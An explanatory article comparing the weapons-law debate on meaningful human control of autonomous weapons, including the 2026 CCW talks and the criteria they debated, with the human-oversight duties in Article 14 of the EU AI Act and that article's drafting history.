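# Meaningful human control of weapons and human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act: a comparison

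## The two sets of rules and what each one governs

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep real rather than nominal control over the use of force, even when a weapon can find and attack targets by itself. Campaigners, diplomats and militaries have argued about it since 2013, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva. Human oversight is a legal requirement for civilian technology under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. The article obliges the makers of certain risky AI systems to build them so that people can effectively supervise them in use. Both ideas respond to the worry that the person supposedly in charge of a machine may not control it in practice. They belong to different branches of law, and only the European requirement is binding.

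### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. One example is a drone that soldiers release over a stretch of front and that dives on the first object matching a stored image of a tank. A drone that a pilot steers into a tank by video feed does not fit the definition, however advanced its electronics. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflict zones, but that no army has widely deployed drones that do this.

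The official description that governments adopted on 4 September 2026 is more elaborate, covering a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari, who analysed the wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), thinks it may reach further than its drafters meant. An earlier draft used the phrase "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the parts operate together and are capable of the whole sequence. In a network where any of several sensors might supply the data for a strike, nobody can list in advance which parts belong to the weapon. The chair of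 the talks told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this, and the plain wording supports his reading.

States discuss meaningful human control of weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts specific types of weapons through separate protocols. It has 128 member states, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met under the treaty in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and in 2016 the member states set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since.

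UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, reports that in 2023 the member states told the Group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The word "instrument" is deliberately broad and covers both treaties and voluntary guidelines. The Group spent 30 days in formal session between 2024 and 2026, working from a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, which diplomats called the rolling text. The elements it adopted include a requirement of control and human judgment. In den Bosch called the outcome "monumental" at a preparatory meeting days later, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate replied that it fell well below expectations, because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed.

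No binding treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States that use them must still obey international humanitarian law, the general law of armed conflict, which requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Much of the disagreement in the Geneva talks is about whether that general law is enough.

### What the November 2026 conference decided

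The member states returned to that dispute at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the Group to negotiate a new protocol within a year. A second proposal allowed two years. On 4 November, the United States had argued for a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. Under the American timetable, a first version would have been ready by the end of 2029. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 presents the proposals alongside the adopted text in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

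Russia took a harder position. Its delegate told the September meeting that they had seen no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition, and that human control was important but each state should choose its own forms and methods of it. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). China's position is unclear. It told the September meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW, but on 29 October it abstained on a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that called on CCW members to move to negotiations. The resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it.

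Reports of the larger European states' positions are hard to reconcile. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also lists "European and NATO states" in general among those willing to have a protocol. In its own September statement, Britain committed to neither and asked for a new mandate that would build on the Group's results and command broad support.

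The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a treaty at the midpoint of the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported the coalition's worldwide count of 130 and its estimate that only about a dozen states were opposed. Supporters were a large majority by either count, but this helped them little under the consensus rule.

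In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International describes how the text was cut back overnight. By his account, the majority first gave up the word "protocol" in favour of an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to that phrase. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold wanted a treaty, which may colour his account, but the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the central point. He told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The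 New Indian Express, 2026).

The Group therefore has two more years to draft an instrument whose legal force is undecided. Its 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, but it will now write the instrument itself. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the member states in 2028. The report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so any state that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a recommendation for a treaty.

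### The AI Act and its high-risk systems

The AI Act is built like a product-safety law and sorts AI systems by risk. It forbids a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Its strictest design and use duties apply to high-risk systems. Some other systems carry only transparency duties (a chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine), and most of the rest carry few duties or none. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind well-known chatbots, have a separate chapter.

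An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is under Annex I, which lists EU product laws on goods such as lifts and medical devices. A system that is itself such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The second is under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk.

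The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system. If the system is software that ranks job applicants, the provider is the company that sells it, the deployer is the firm that recruits with it, and the overseer is the employee the firm assigns to monitor the rankings. The arrangement is meant to protect the applicants, who have no part in the oversight.

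### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that natural persons (human beings, not companies) can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. This duty also covers the interface people use to work with the system.

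Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a recruiter in a hurry might let ranking software reject applicants even though the instructions say that a person should decide. Oversight matters most where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

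Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 is the longest and the one that most resembles a definition of oversight. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer is able, "as appropriate and proportionate":

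- (a) to understand the system's capacities and limitations properly, and to monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says;
- (c) to interpret the output correctly;
- (d) to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
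- (e) to intervene in its operation, or to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The overseer must be able to do everything on this list. Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties, which include choosing a suitable person for the role and giving that person the training and authority to act.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing features such as faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where two checks are deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

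These duties do not apply yet. Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed both dates. They are now 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, which cites Article 113(c) of the Act. The Omnibus seems to have left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The Commission's text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 14.

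### Why the two sets of rules hardly ever meet

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so no part of the Act applies to weapons. The exclusion applies regardless of who is involved, so it covers a private contractor working for an army as well as the army itself. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies this partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The EU legislature therefore left the subject to the kind of process that stalled in Geneva in November 2026.

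The word "exclusively" leaves a small overlap, because the same software can fall under both sets of rules when different users put it to different uses. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to a border police force, the Act covers the police version but not the army's, and Article 14 applies if Annex III lists the police use. A system first used by the army comes under the Act when it moves to civilian or police work. The two texts also use different tests for scope. The September 2026 description defines an autonomous weapon by what a combination of components can do, while Article 2(3) applies according to the purpose for which someone sells or uses the system.

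The law of armed conflict regulates attacks and addresses the states and soldiers who carry them out. Nobody can hold a machine to account for breaking the law, so "the commander remains accountable", as Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, put it in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The AI Act regulates products and their professional use. A provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before it goes on sale, and public authorities can order corrections or impose fines afterwards. A provider can therefore breach Article 14 by selling a system that people cannot effectively oversee, even if the system harms nobody. The central question in the weapons debate is whether a particular attack that put people in danger was under human control.

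### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Both debates borrow terms from control engineering, where the "loop" is a machine's repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. In the weapons debate, a human is in the loop if the weapon can attack only on a person's command, and on the loop if the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch, made these two terms familiar and added a third, out of the loop, for weapons that act without human input.

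The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used the same terms with different meanings in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Human in the loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considers neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human on the loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation. This is looser than the military usage, in which the person on the loop must be able to stop an attack already under way. The guidelines also define human in command as the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

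Article 14 does not use the terms "human in the loop", "human on the loop" or "human in command", but its provisions can be sorted by them. The power in paragraph 4(d) to decide not to use the system belongs to a human in command. The stop button in paragraph 4(e) suits a human on the loop in the military sense. Only paragraph 5 requires a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the deployer cannot act on a match until two people have confirmed it.

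## What makes control "meaningful" in the weapons debate

A person in the loop does not necessarily have meaningful control of a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the targets or why the light came on. Hardly anyone in the weapons debate would say that this person has meaningful control, but participants disagree about what the person would need to have it.

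### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on the United Kingdom's policy on autonomous weapons. As Horowitz and Scharre summarise it, the paper set three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners of an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing any particular object as a target, the objectives of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
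- **Action.** A person must take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The phrase "meaningful human control" became a major theme at the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, presented a stricter list of requirements there. Under this list, the commander must have a complete picture of the target area and be able to respond to any changes since the planning. The commander must also take an active mental part in the attack, with time to deliberate on the target, the need to strike it and the harm that might follow, and must have a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly. A 2014 report by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) paid more attention to the weapon,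 including its predictability, the operator's understanding of it, its mobility, and limits on the area and time in which it operates.

In a briefing for the 2014 meeting, Article 36 treated "appropriate" or "necessary" as equivalents of "meaningful", and "human judgement" or "human involvement" as equivalents of "human control". Diplomats have since spent years arguing over these substitutions.

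### A standard drawn from existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought that weapons nobody objects to would fail the requirements on ICRAC's list. Commanders have lacked full knowledge of the target area since the days of the catapult, and a stone cannot be called back once it has left a sling. They argue that a definition cannot show what autonomy changes if it describes a kind of control that has hardly ever existed in war.

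They started instead from the ways in which people control weapons now. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, gets all the information from sensors and computers, and leaves the guidance of the missile to another computer. In a planned strike on a fixed target, lawyers, staff and commanders choose the target and the pilot only delivers the bomb. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles without a human command for each shot. People set the rules of engagement for these systems, decide when to activate them, and watch them in order to switch them off if the situation changes. Horowitz and Scharre regard control as meaningful in all these cases, and derive three components from them:

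1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

No single person needs to have all the information. The pilot may rely on the people who chose the target, who are responsible for that choice. The list does not include the power to recall a weapon.

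This is a fair answer to ICRAC, but the method partly decides the result, because no accepted weapon can fail a standard based on accepted weapons. The method also helps less with new cases, such as a weapon whose operator knows as much at launch as a missile crew does, but which then spends an hour searching a town for targets. CNAS was itself cautious about how far the components applied. In a statement to the April 2015 Geneva meeting, CNAS (2015) presented them as a description of how people control weapons that are not autonomous, and took no position on whether the treaty should adopt the concept.

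Horowitz and Scharre also identified a disagreement that continues in the talks. In one view, meaningful human control is a principle of design and use that helps people comply with the existing law of war. In the other, which they call maximalist, it is a separate legal requirement, so a weapon without it would be unlawful even if it could satisfy every existing rule.

### Later accounts

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the 2016 meeting in Geneva, expanded Article 36's three requirements of 2013 to four elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context of use. Human judgement and action must be timely, with the potential for timely intervention. There must also be accountability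 to a certain standard. The first element is the main addition, since the 2013 list placed demands almost entirely on people. It matters because good information about a target area is of little use if the weapon behaves erratically there.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, sorts the means of control into three groups. People can restrict the weapon by limiting its targets, effects, and area and duration of operation, and by building in ways to deactivate it. They can control the environment, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary. Boulanin and colleagues present these measures as ways to reduce or compensate for the unpredictability of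 autonomous weapons, so a commander who cannot supervise a weapon would have to rely more on the other two groups.

The ICRC set out its current position in *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the last session of the Geneva talks. It asked states to keep the draft's measures on human judgement and control, and its requirements for realistic testing and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions, which it called essential to making control meaningful. It also asked states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC still used the older phrase in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued on 18 November, during the Review Conference.

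### The American standard of judgment

US policy uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense adopted it in Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, a few months before Article 36 published its paper, and kept it when reissuing the directive in January 2023. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of judgment. A commander can also exercise judgment before launch and have no further contact with the weapon, whereas "control" suggests continuing influence over it.

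The directive's practical requirements are demanding all the same. Horowitz and Scharre list the following from the 2012 version:

- safety features in hardware and software;
- testing in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt;
- an interface that makes the system's operation transparent to trained operators;
- clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions;
- limits on operating time;
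- protection against tampering and cyberattack;
- training for operators and doctrine for using the weapon.

This is more concrete than anything in Article 36's paper. But it is a government's instruction to its own forces, and that government decides what level of judgment is appropriate.

The American delegate took a similar line in Geneva on 1 September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate said three measures were always necessary under the existing law on attacks: using the weapon within a responsible chain of human command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting harm to civilians. Measures for intervening in the weapon's operation or neutralising it were needed only as far as feasible. The delegate also asked for firmer language than the chair's draft, which called for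 people who can limit a weapon's effects. The delegate objected that the law requires people to actually limit those effects where the rules on attacks make it necessary, not just to be able to.

### Four recurring criteria

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two Italian scholars of the subject, observe that even supporters of the requirement have not settled its content (Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*). The lists overlap a good deal, though, and four criteria recur in them:

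- **Predictability:** people can anticipate, well enough to judge an attack lawful, what the weapon will do and what effects it will have.
- **Limits on context:** people confine the weapon to certain targets, places and times, or to a certain scale of operation.
- **Ability to intervene:** people can stop, redirect or deactivate the weapon after activating it.
- **Operator understanding:** the people who use the weapon know how it works, where it fails and what situation they are sending it into.

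| Account | Predictability | Limits on context | Ability to intervene | Operator understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Only as information on effects | No | No, only a human act to start the attack | Yes, mainly of the target and mission |
| ICRAC (2014) | No | No | Yes | Yes, full awareness of the target area |
| UNIDIR (2014) | Yes | Yes, area and time | No | Yes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Through design and testing | No | No | Yes |
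| Roff and Moyes | Yes | No, only information on context | Yes | Yes |
| SIPRI and ICRC (2020) | As the aim of the other measures | Yes | Yes | Implied in supervision |
| ICRC (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through explainable systems |
| US directive (2012) | Through realistic testing | Yes, time | Yes | Yes |

Of the four criteria, operator understanding has the broadest support, and the early accounts disagree most about intervention. The American directive and the ICRC's position both touch on all four, so supporters and opponents of a treaty disagree less about what control consists of than about how strict each criterion must be and whether the law requires it.

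Other papers weight the criteria differently. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes a test of time, geography and "discernment", the first two of which are limits on context. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), from the German parliament's research service, has no separate heading for such limits. Its criteria are information and understanding, predictability, monitoring with the possibility of intervening, effective means of intervention, and the attribution of responsibility. Several older lists also include responsibility, or accountability, but it is better understood as a reason for having control than as a means of exercising it. Philosophers explicitly connect responsibility to control when they ask whether a system's behaviour tracks human reasons and traces back to a person who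 can answer for it.

### The measures in the December 2025 draft

By 2025, the phrase under discussion in Geneva was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It was already a concession. Belgium reminded the September 2026 session that it and many others had begun by asking for meaningful human control. The new phrase was also unclear. The chair, In den Bosch, had submitted a background paper on it, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), but Reaching Critical Will reported that delegates were still debating its meaning that September.

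The draft of 18 December 2025, published as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), deals with control in part III. (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts and lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Under paragraph 6, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. That puts the draft closer to the first of the two views that Horowitz and Scharre described, since control serves compliance and has no separate standing. Paragraph 7 then lists what states should do to ensure it:

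- (A) operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessment of the legal obligations and due regard for ethical considerations;
- (B) ensure that the people responsible for its use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself;
- (C) ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission;
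- (D) ensure that people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- (E) limit it to a defined perimeter and to military objects, so as to minimise harm to civilians.

The list is weaker than it first appears, because its verb is "should" and because "inter alia" leaves it open. The "and/or" in (D) also allows a self-destruct timer to replace a human-operated off switch. Measure (B) is the most important because it combines predictability with limits on context and specifies who must be able to make the predictions.

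Paragraph 7 does not mention operator understanding, which the draft covers later, in part IV, under testing and training, and in part V, on accountability. Part V asks states to provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. In *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed those provisions as contributing to users' functional understanding, which it called a key component of meaningful human control. On that reading, the draft's account of control extends well beyond paragraph 7, where the word appears.

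### How "human" moved

The draft that in den Bosch circulated in July 2026 used the phrase "human judgment and control", without "context-appropriate", and specified that this did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. At the Group's last session, at the end of August, he proposed "control and human judgment" as a compromise, so that "human" modified only "judgment". A second sentence specified that human beings exercise the control directly or indirectly, provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the weapon's use will comply with international humanitarian law.

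Israel supported the change. Its delegate argued on 1 September that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggests continuing human control over a weapon in operation. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan a mission and decide to activate the system, without supervising every stage. Israel also objected to the second sentence because it might require a person to make a new determination for each use. It proposed to require only that the weapon's use comply with the law, and to leave open how people achieve that.

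The United Kingdom backed the new order for a different reason. The British delegate described human mechanisms as one part of the broader set of controls that armed forces apply to their weapons. On this account, the judgment that the law requires about expected effects and military advantage must remain human. Measures of control, applied both to the weapon and to the circumstances of its use, put that judgment into effect. This argument is more careful than Israel's and fits the way a modern military works, but it leaves unspecified who exercises "control", and critics concentrated on this gap.

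Pakistan made the sharpest criticism. It argued that only humans can set the area and duration, choose the target profile and keep the means of deactivation, so a text that attaches "human" to "judgment" but not to "control" invites the idea that a machine might control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the same meeting, asked states to link "human" to both words. Panama also preferred the original order, partly because someone must be legally responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a violation, but would accept the new order together with stronger language from Ireland. China, which often sides with the opponents of detailed limits, also wanted the old phrase back, arguing that human control should be the core of the provision and already includes judgment. Greece could accept the reversal because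 the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control.

Most of these states did not want constant control. Norway and Pakistan expressly disclaimed it, and China wanted to keep the sentence that ruled it out. Sri Lanka came closest to demanding it, calling "indirect" control a loophole that would let machines attack without real-time supervision. But it too acknowledged the practical difficulties. So Israel was guarding against a reading that few delegations defended. The harder question was whether sound judgment before launch is enough.

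### Control over the machine and control over its effects

The ICRC's delegate told the Group that the law of armed conflict requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. People must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC regards this requirement as a consequence of existing rules, not a new standard.

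A naval commander might release an autonomous weapon over a small, closely watched stretch of sea where the only vessels are enemy warships. The commander cannot steer the weapon or call it back, but has tightly limited what it can hit, and it shuts itself down after 20 minutes. In a second case, an operator might watch a live feed from a weapon over a crowded town and have an abort button, while the weapon picks targets faster than anyone can assess them. The operator has more control over the machine than the commander does but much less over its effects, so the first case is easier to defend on the ICRC's approach.

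This concedes the main point to Israel and Türkiye, since nobody has to control the weapon throughout its operation. But users who give up the ability to steer a weapon after launch must instead know what it will do and restrict where it can do it. The ICRC therefore insisted that all the listed measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if their details vary. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, so the measures were already a bare minimum, and warned that making them optional would make them meaningless.

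Bangladesh's delegate made a related complaint about the chair's compromise, saying that words such as "can limit" and "taking into account" might make safeguards optional. The delegate added that indirect control should not be reduced to a remote or procedural role. Israel and Australia, by contrast, saw the same list as a set of tools from which states choose what the circumstances require, because they regarded control and human judgment as a means of complying with the law, not a legal obligation in their own right.

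Pakistan read the chair's second sentence as allowing a state to meet its duty by deciding in good faith, before an attack, that the weapon would comply, whatever the weapon then did. Its delegate argued that care is a standard of conduct, and that a commander may exercise it without having the capacity to act. Norway shared this concern about timing and cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires constant care to spare civilians. That can mean reassessing an attack when circumstances change.

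Ireland proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore and Finland thought this implied something close to continuous control, which Singapore considered unworkable in air defence. Norway replied that the words meant only that whenever the law calls for a judgment, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon. Norway's reading answers the conceptual objection, but it still requires some way of reaching a weapon after launch in any attack where the law may call for reassessment. That would seriously restrict an army that wants weapons for areas where the enemy jams radio links.

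### What the Group adopted

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and sent the control paragraphs to an informal meeting that evening, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. Switzerland called the text the minimum it could accept and warned against further cuts, but more followed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the reference to ethical considerations, the references to design and development, and the wording on predictability and related qualities. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

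The requirement remained in its reversed form. According to a United Nations record, the chair, in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures. Human Rights Watch describes the legal scope more narrowly, as international humanitarian law alone. The chair's phrase resembles one that the United States had proposed on 1 September, which Norway understood to include human rights law wherever it applies in war. If the chair's summary follows the text closely, this requirement lost less of its scope than Human Rights Watch suggests.

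Türkiye stated its interpretation before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September. It joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC could accept both points. But Türkiye does not want the Group's work to lead to a binding instrument, while the ICRC wants one with prohibitions that go beyond existing law.

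## Whether Article 14 descends from the weapons debate

The drafting documents do not establish that the EU adapted Article 14 from the weapons debate in Geneva. Article 14 and the weapons texts both call for the person in charge to know what the system can do and to be able to step in, and the weapons debate was already eight years old when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The phrase "meaningful human control" also reached Brussels in 2018. But the Commission's plans for civilian AI soon used other terms, and most of what Article 14 requires resembles civilian law and research more closely than it does the weapons texts.

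Article 14 could resemble texts from the weapons debate for three reasons. Its drafters may have taken a requirement directly from a weapons text. A citation, a drafter's testimony, or wording too distinctive to be a coincidence would prove this. The two fields may also share vocabulary. Finding the same terms in both would show this, but not which field had them first or whether both got them from somewhere else. Finally, people in each field may have faced the same problem, a supervisor who cannot really supervise, and separately worked out similar answers. An older civilian source for a requirement would suggest this.

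### How the phrase came and went

The best evidence of borrowing is the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (March 2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission. The group wrote that meaningful human control "was first suggested" for weapons, and cited the campaign group Article 36. It saw a broad consensus that such control is essential for moral responsibility, in self-driving cars as well as autonomous weapons. It also remarked that the software in an autonomous weapon is not very different from that in many civilian systems, which is an obvious reason to apply one principle to both. The statement's rapporteur, the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, had co-written an account of meaningful human control.

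However, the group did not include the phrase "meaningful human control" in the nine principles it proposed. The closest is the principle of autonomy, under which people must be able to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to a machine. The group added that without transparency and predictability, users could not "intervene or terminate" a system when they thought it morally necessary. In a passage on human dignity, it asked for "meaningful human intervention and participation", which keeps the word "meaningful" but is a looser requirement than control. The group also drew on debates outside Geneva when it asked whether people would serve as moral "crumple zones", present only to absorb liability. Koulu (2020) explains in *Human Control over Automation* that Madeleine Elish developed that idea from a nuclear accident and an air crash.

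The Commission was then setting up its High-Level Expert Group on AI. Its announcement, which Wired-Gov carried, asked the experts for guidelines "building on the recent statement" of the ethics group. So there is a documented connection between Article 36 and the experts whose work the Commission later used for its own plans.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) uses the phrase "meaningful human control" only for weapons, when it describes autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without such control. The requirement for AI in general has the heading "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". It calls for more or earlier human intervention depending on how strongly a system affects society, and it would let users deviate from the system's recommendations. The draft gives no reason for the different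 wording.

The final guidelines of April 2019 made human agency and oversight one of seven requirements. The European Commission lists human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command as three ways to achieve it. *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, sets out two passages of the guidelines that matter more for Article 14. In the first, human in command can include deciding not to use a system in a particular situation and being able to override its decisions. The second is a checklist question about whether the organisation ensured "a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation". Paragraphs 4(d) and 4(e) of Article 14 contain the same ideas in nearly the same words.

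The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) left military AI out of its scope, and its passage on human oversight does not mention meaningful human control. The Commission gave four examples of what oversight might involve:

- a person approves an output before it takes effect, such as a refusal of social security benefits;
- the output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card;
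- someone monitors the system in operation and can deactivate it, for instance with a stop button in a driverless car;
- designers build in limits, so that the car stops when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

The examples on this list can be explained without the weapons debate. The benefits and credit examples concern decisions about individuals, which data protection law already covered, and the Commission noted that its plans would leave people's rights under that law intact. The two driverless-car examples concern ordinary product safety.

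By April 2021 the Commission had drafted the five abilities now in paragraph 4. Comparing the proposal, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, with the European Commission's current text shows that Parliament and the Council, which had to agree on the final text, made only modest changes to them. Under the proposal, overseers were to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, while under the Act they are to "properly understand" the relevant ones. "As appropriate to the circumstances" became "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act also added a condition that the stop button must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The two-person rule for biometric identification was already in the proposal, but the exemption for police, migration, border control and asylum was added later.

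According to Pinsent Masons, a report from two Parliament committees proposed going further by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI to give overseers training and "the necessary resources", and requiring providers to make sure overseers knew about automation bias. The Act leaves training mainly to Article 26. None of these changes brought the text closer to the language of the weapons talks.

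### Older civilian sources

The term "meaningful" has a separate history in data protection. EU law has restricted decisions made by computers alone since 1995, eighteen years before Article 36 coined "meaningful human control". The current rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every result. Koulu cites the legal scholar Maja Brkan, who argues that this is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision. Pinsent Masons report that Britain's data protection regulator also rejects review that is only a "token gesture". An employee who approves everything is in much the same position as the operator Horowitz and Scharre describe, who presses a button whenever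 a light comes on.

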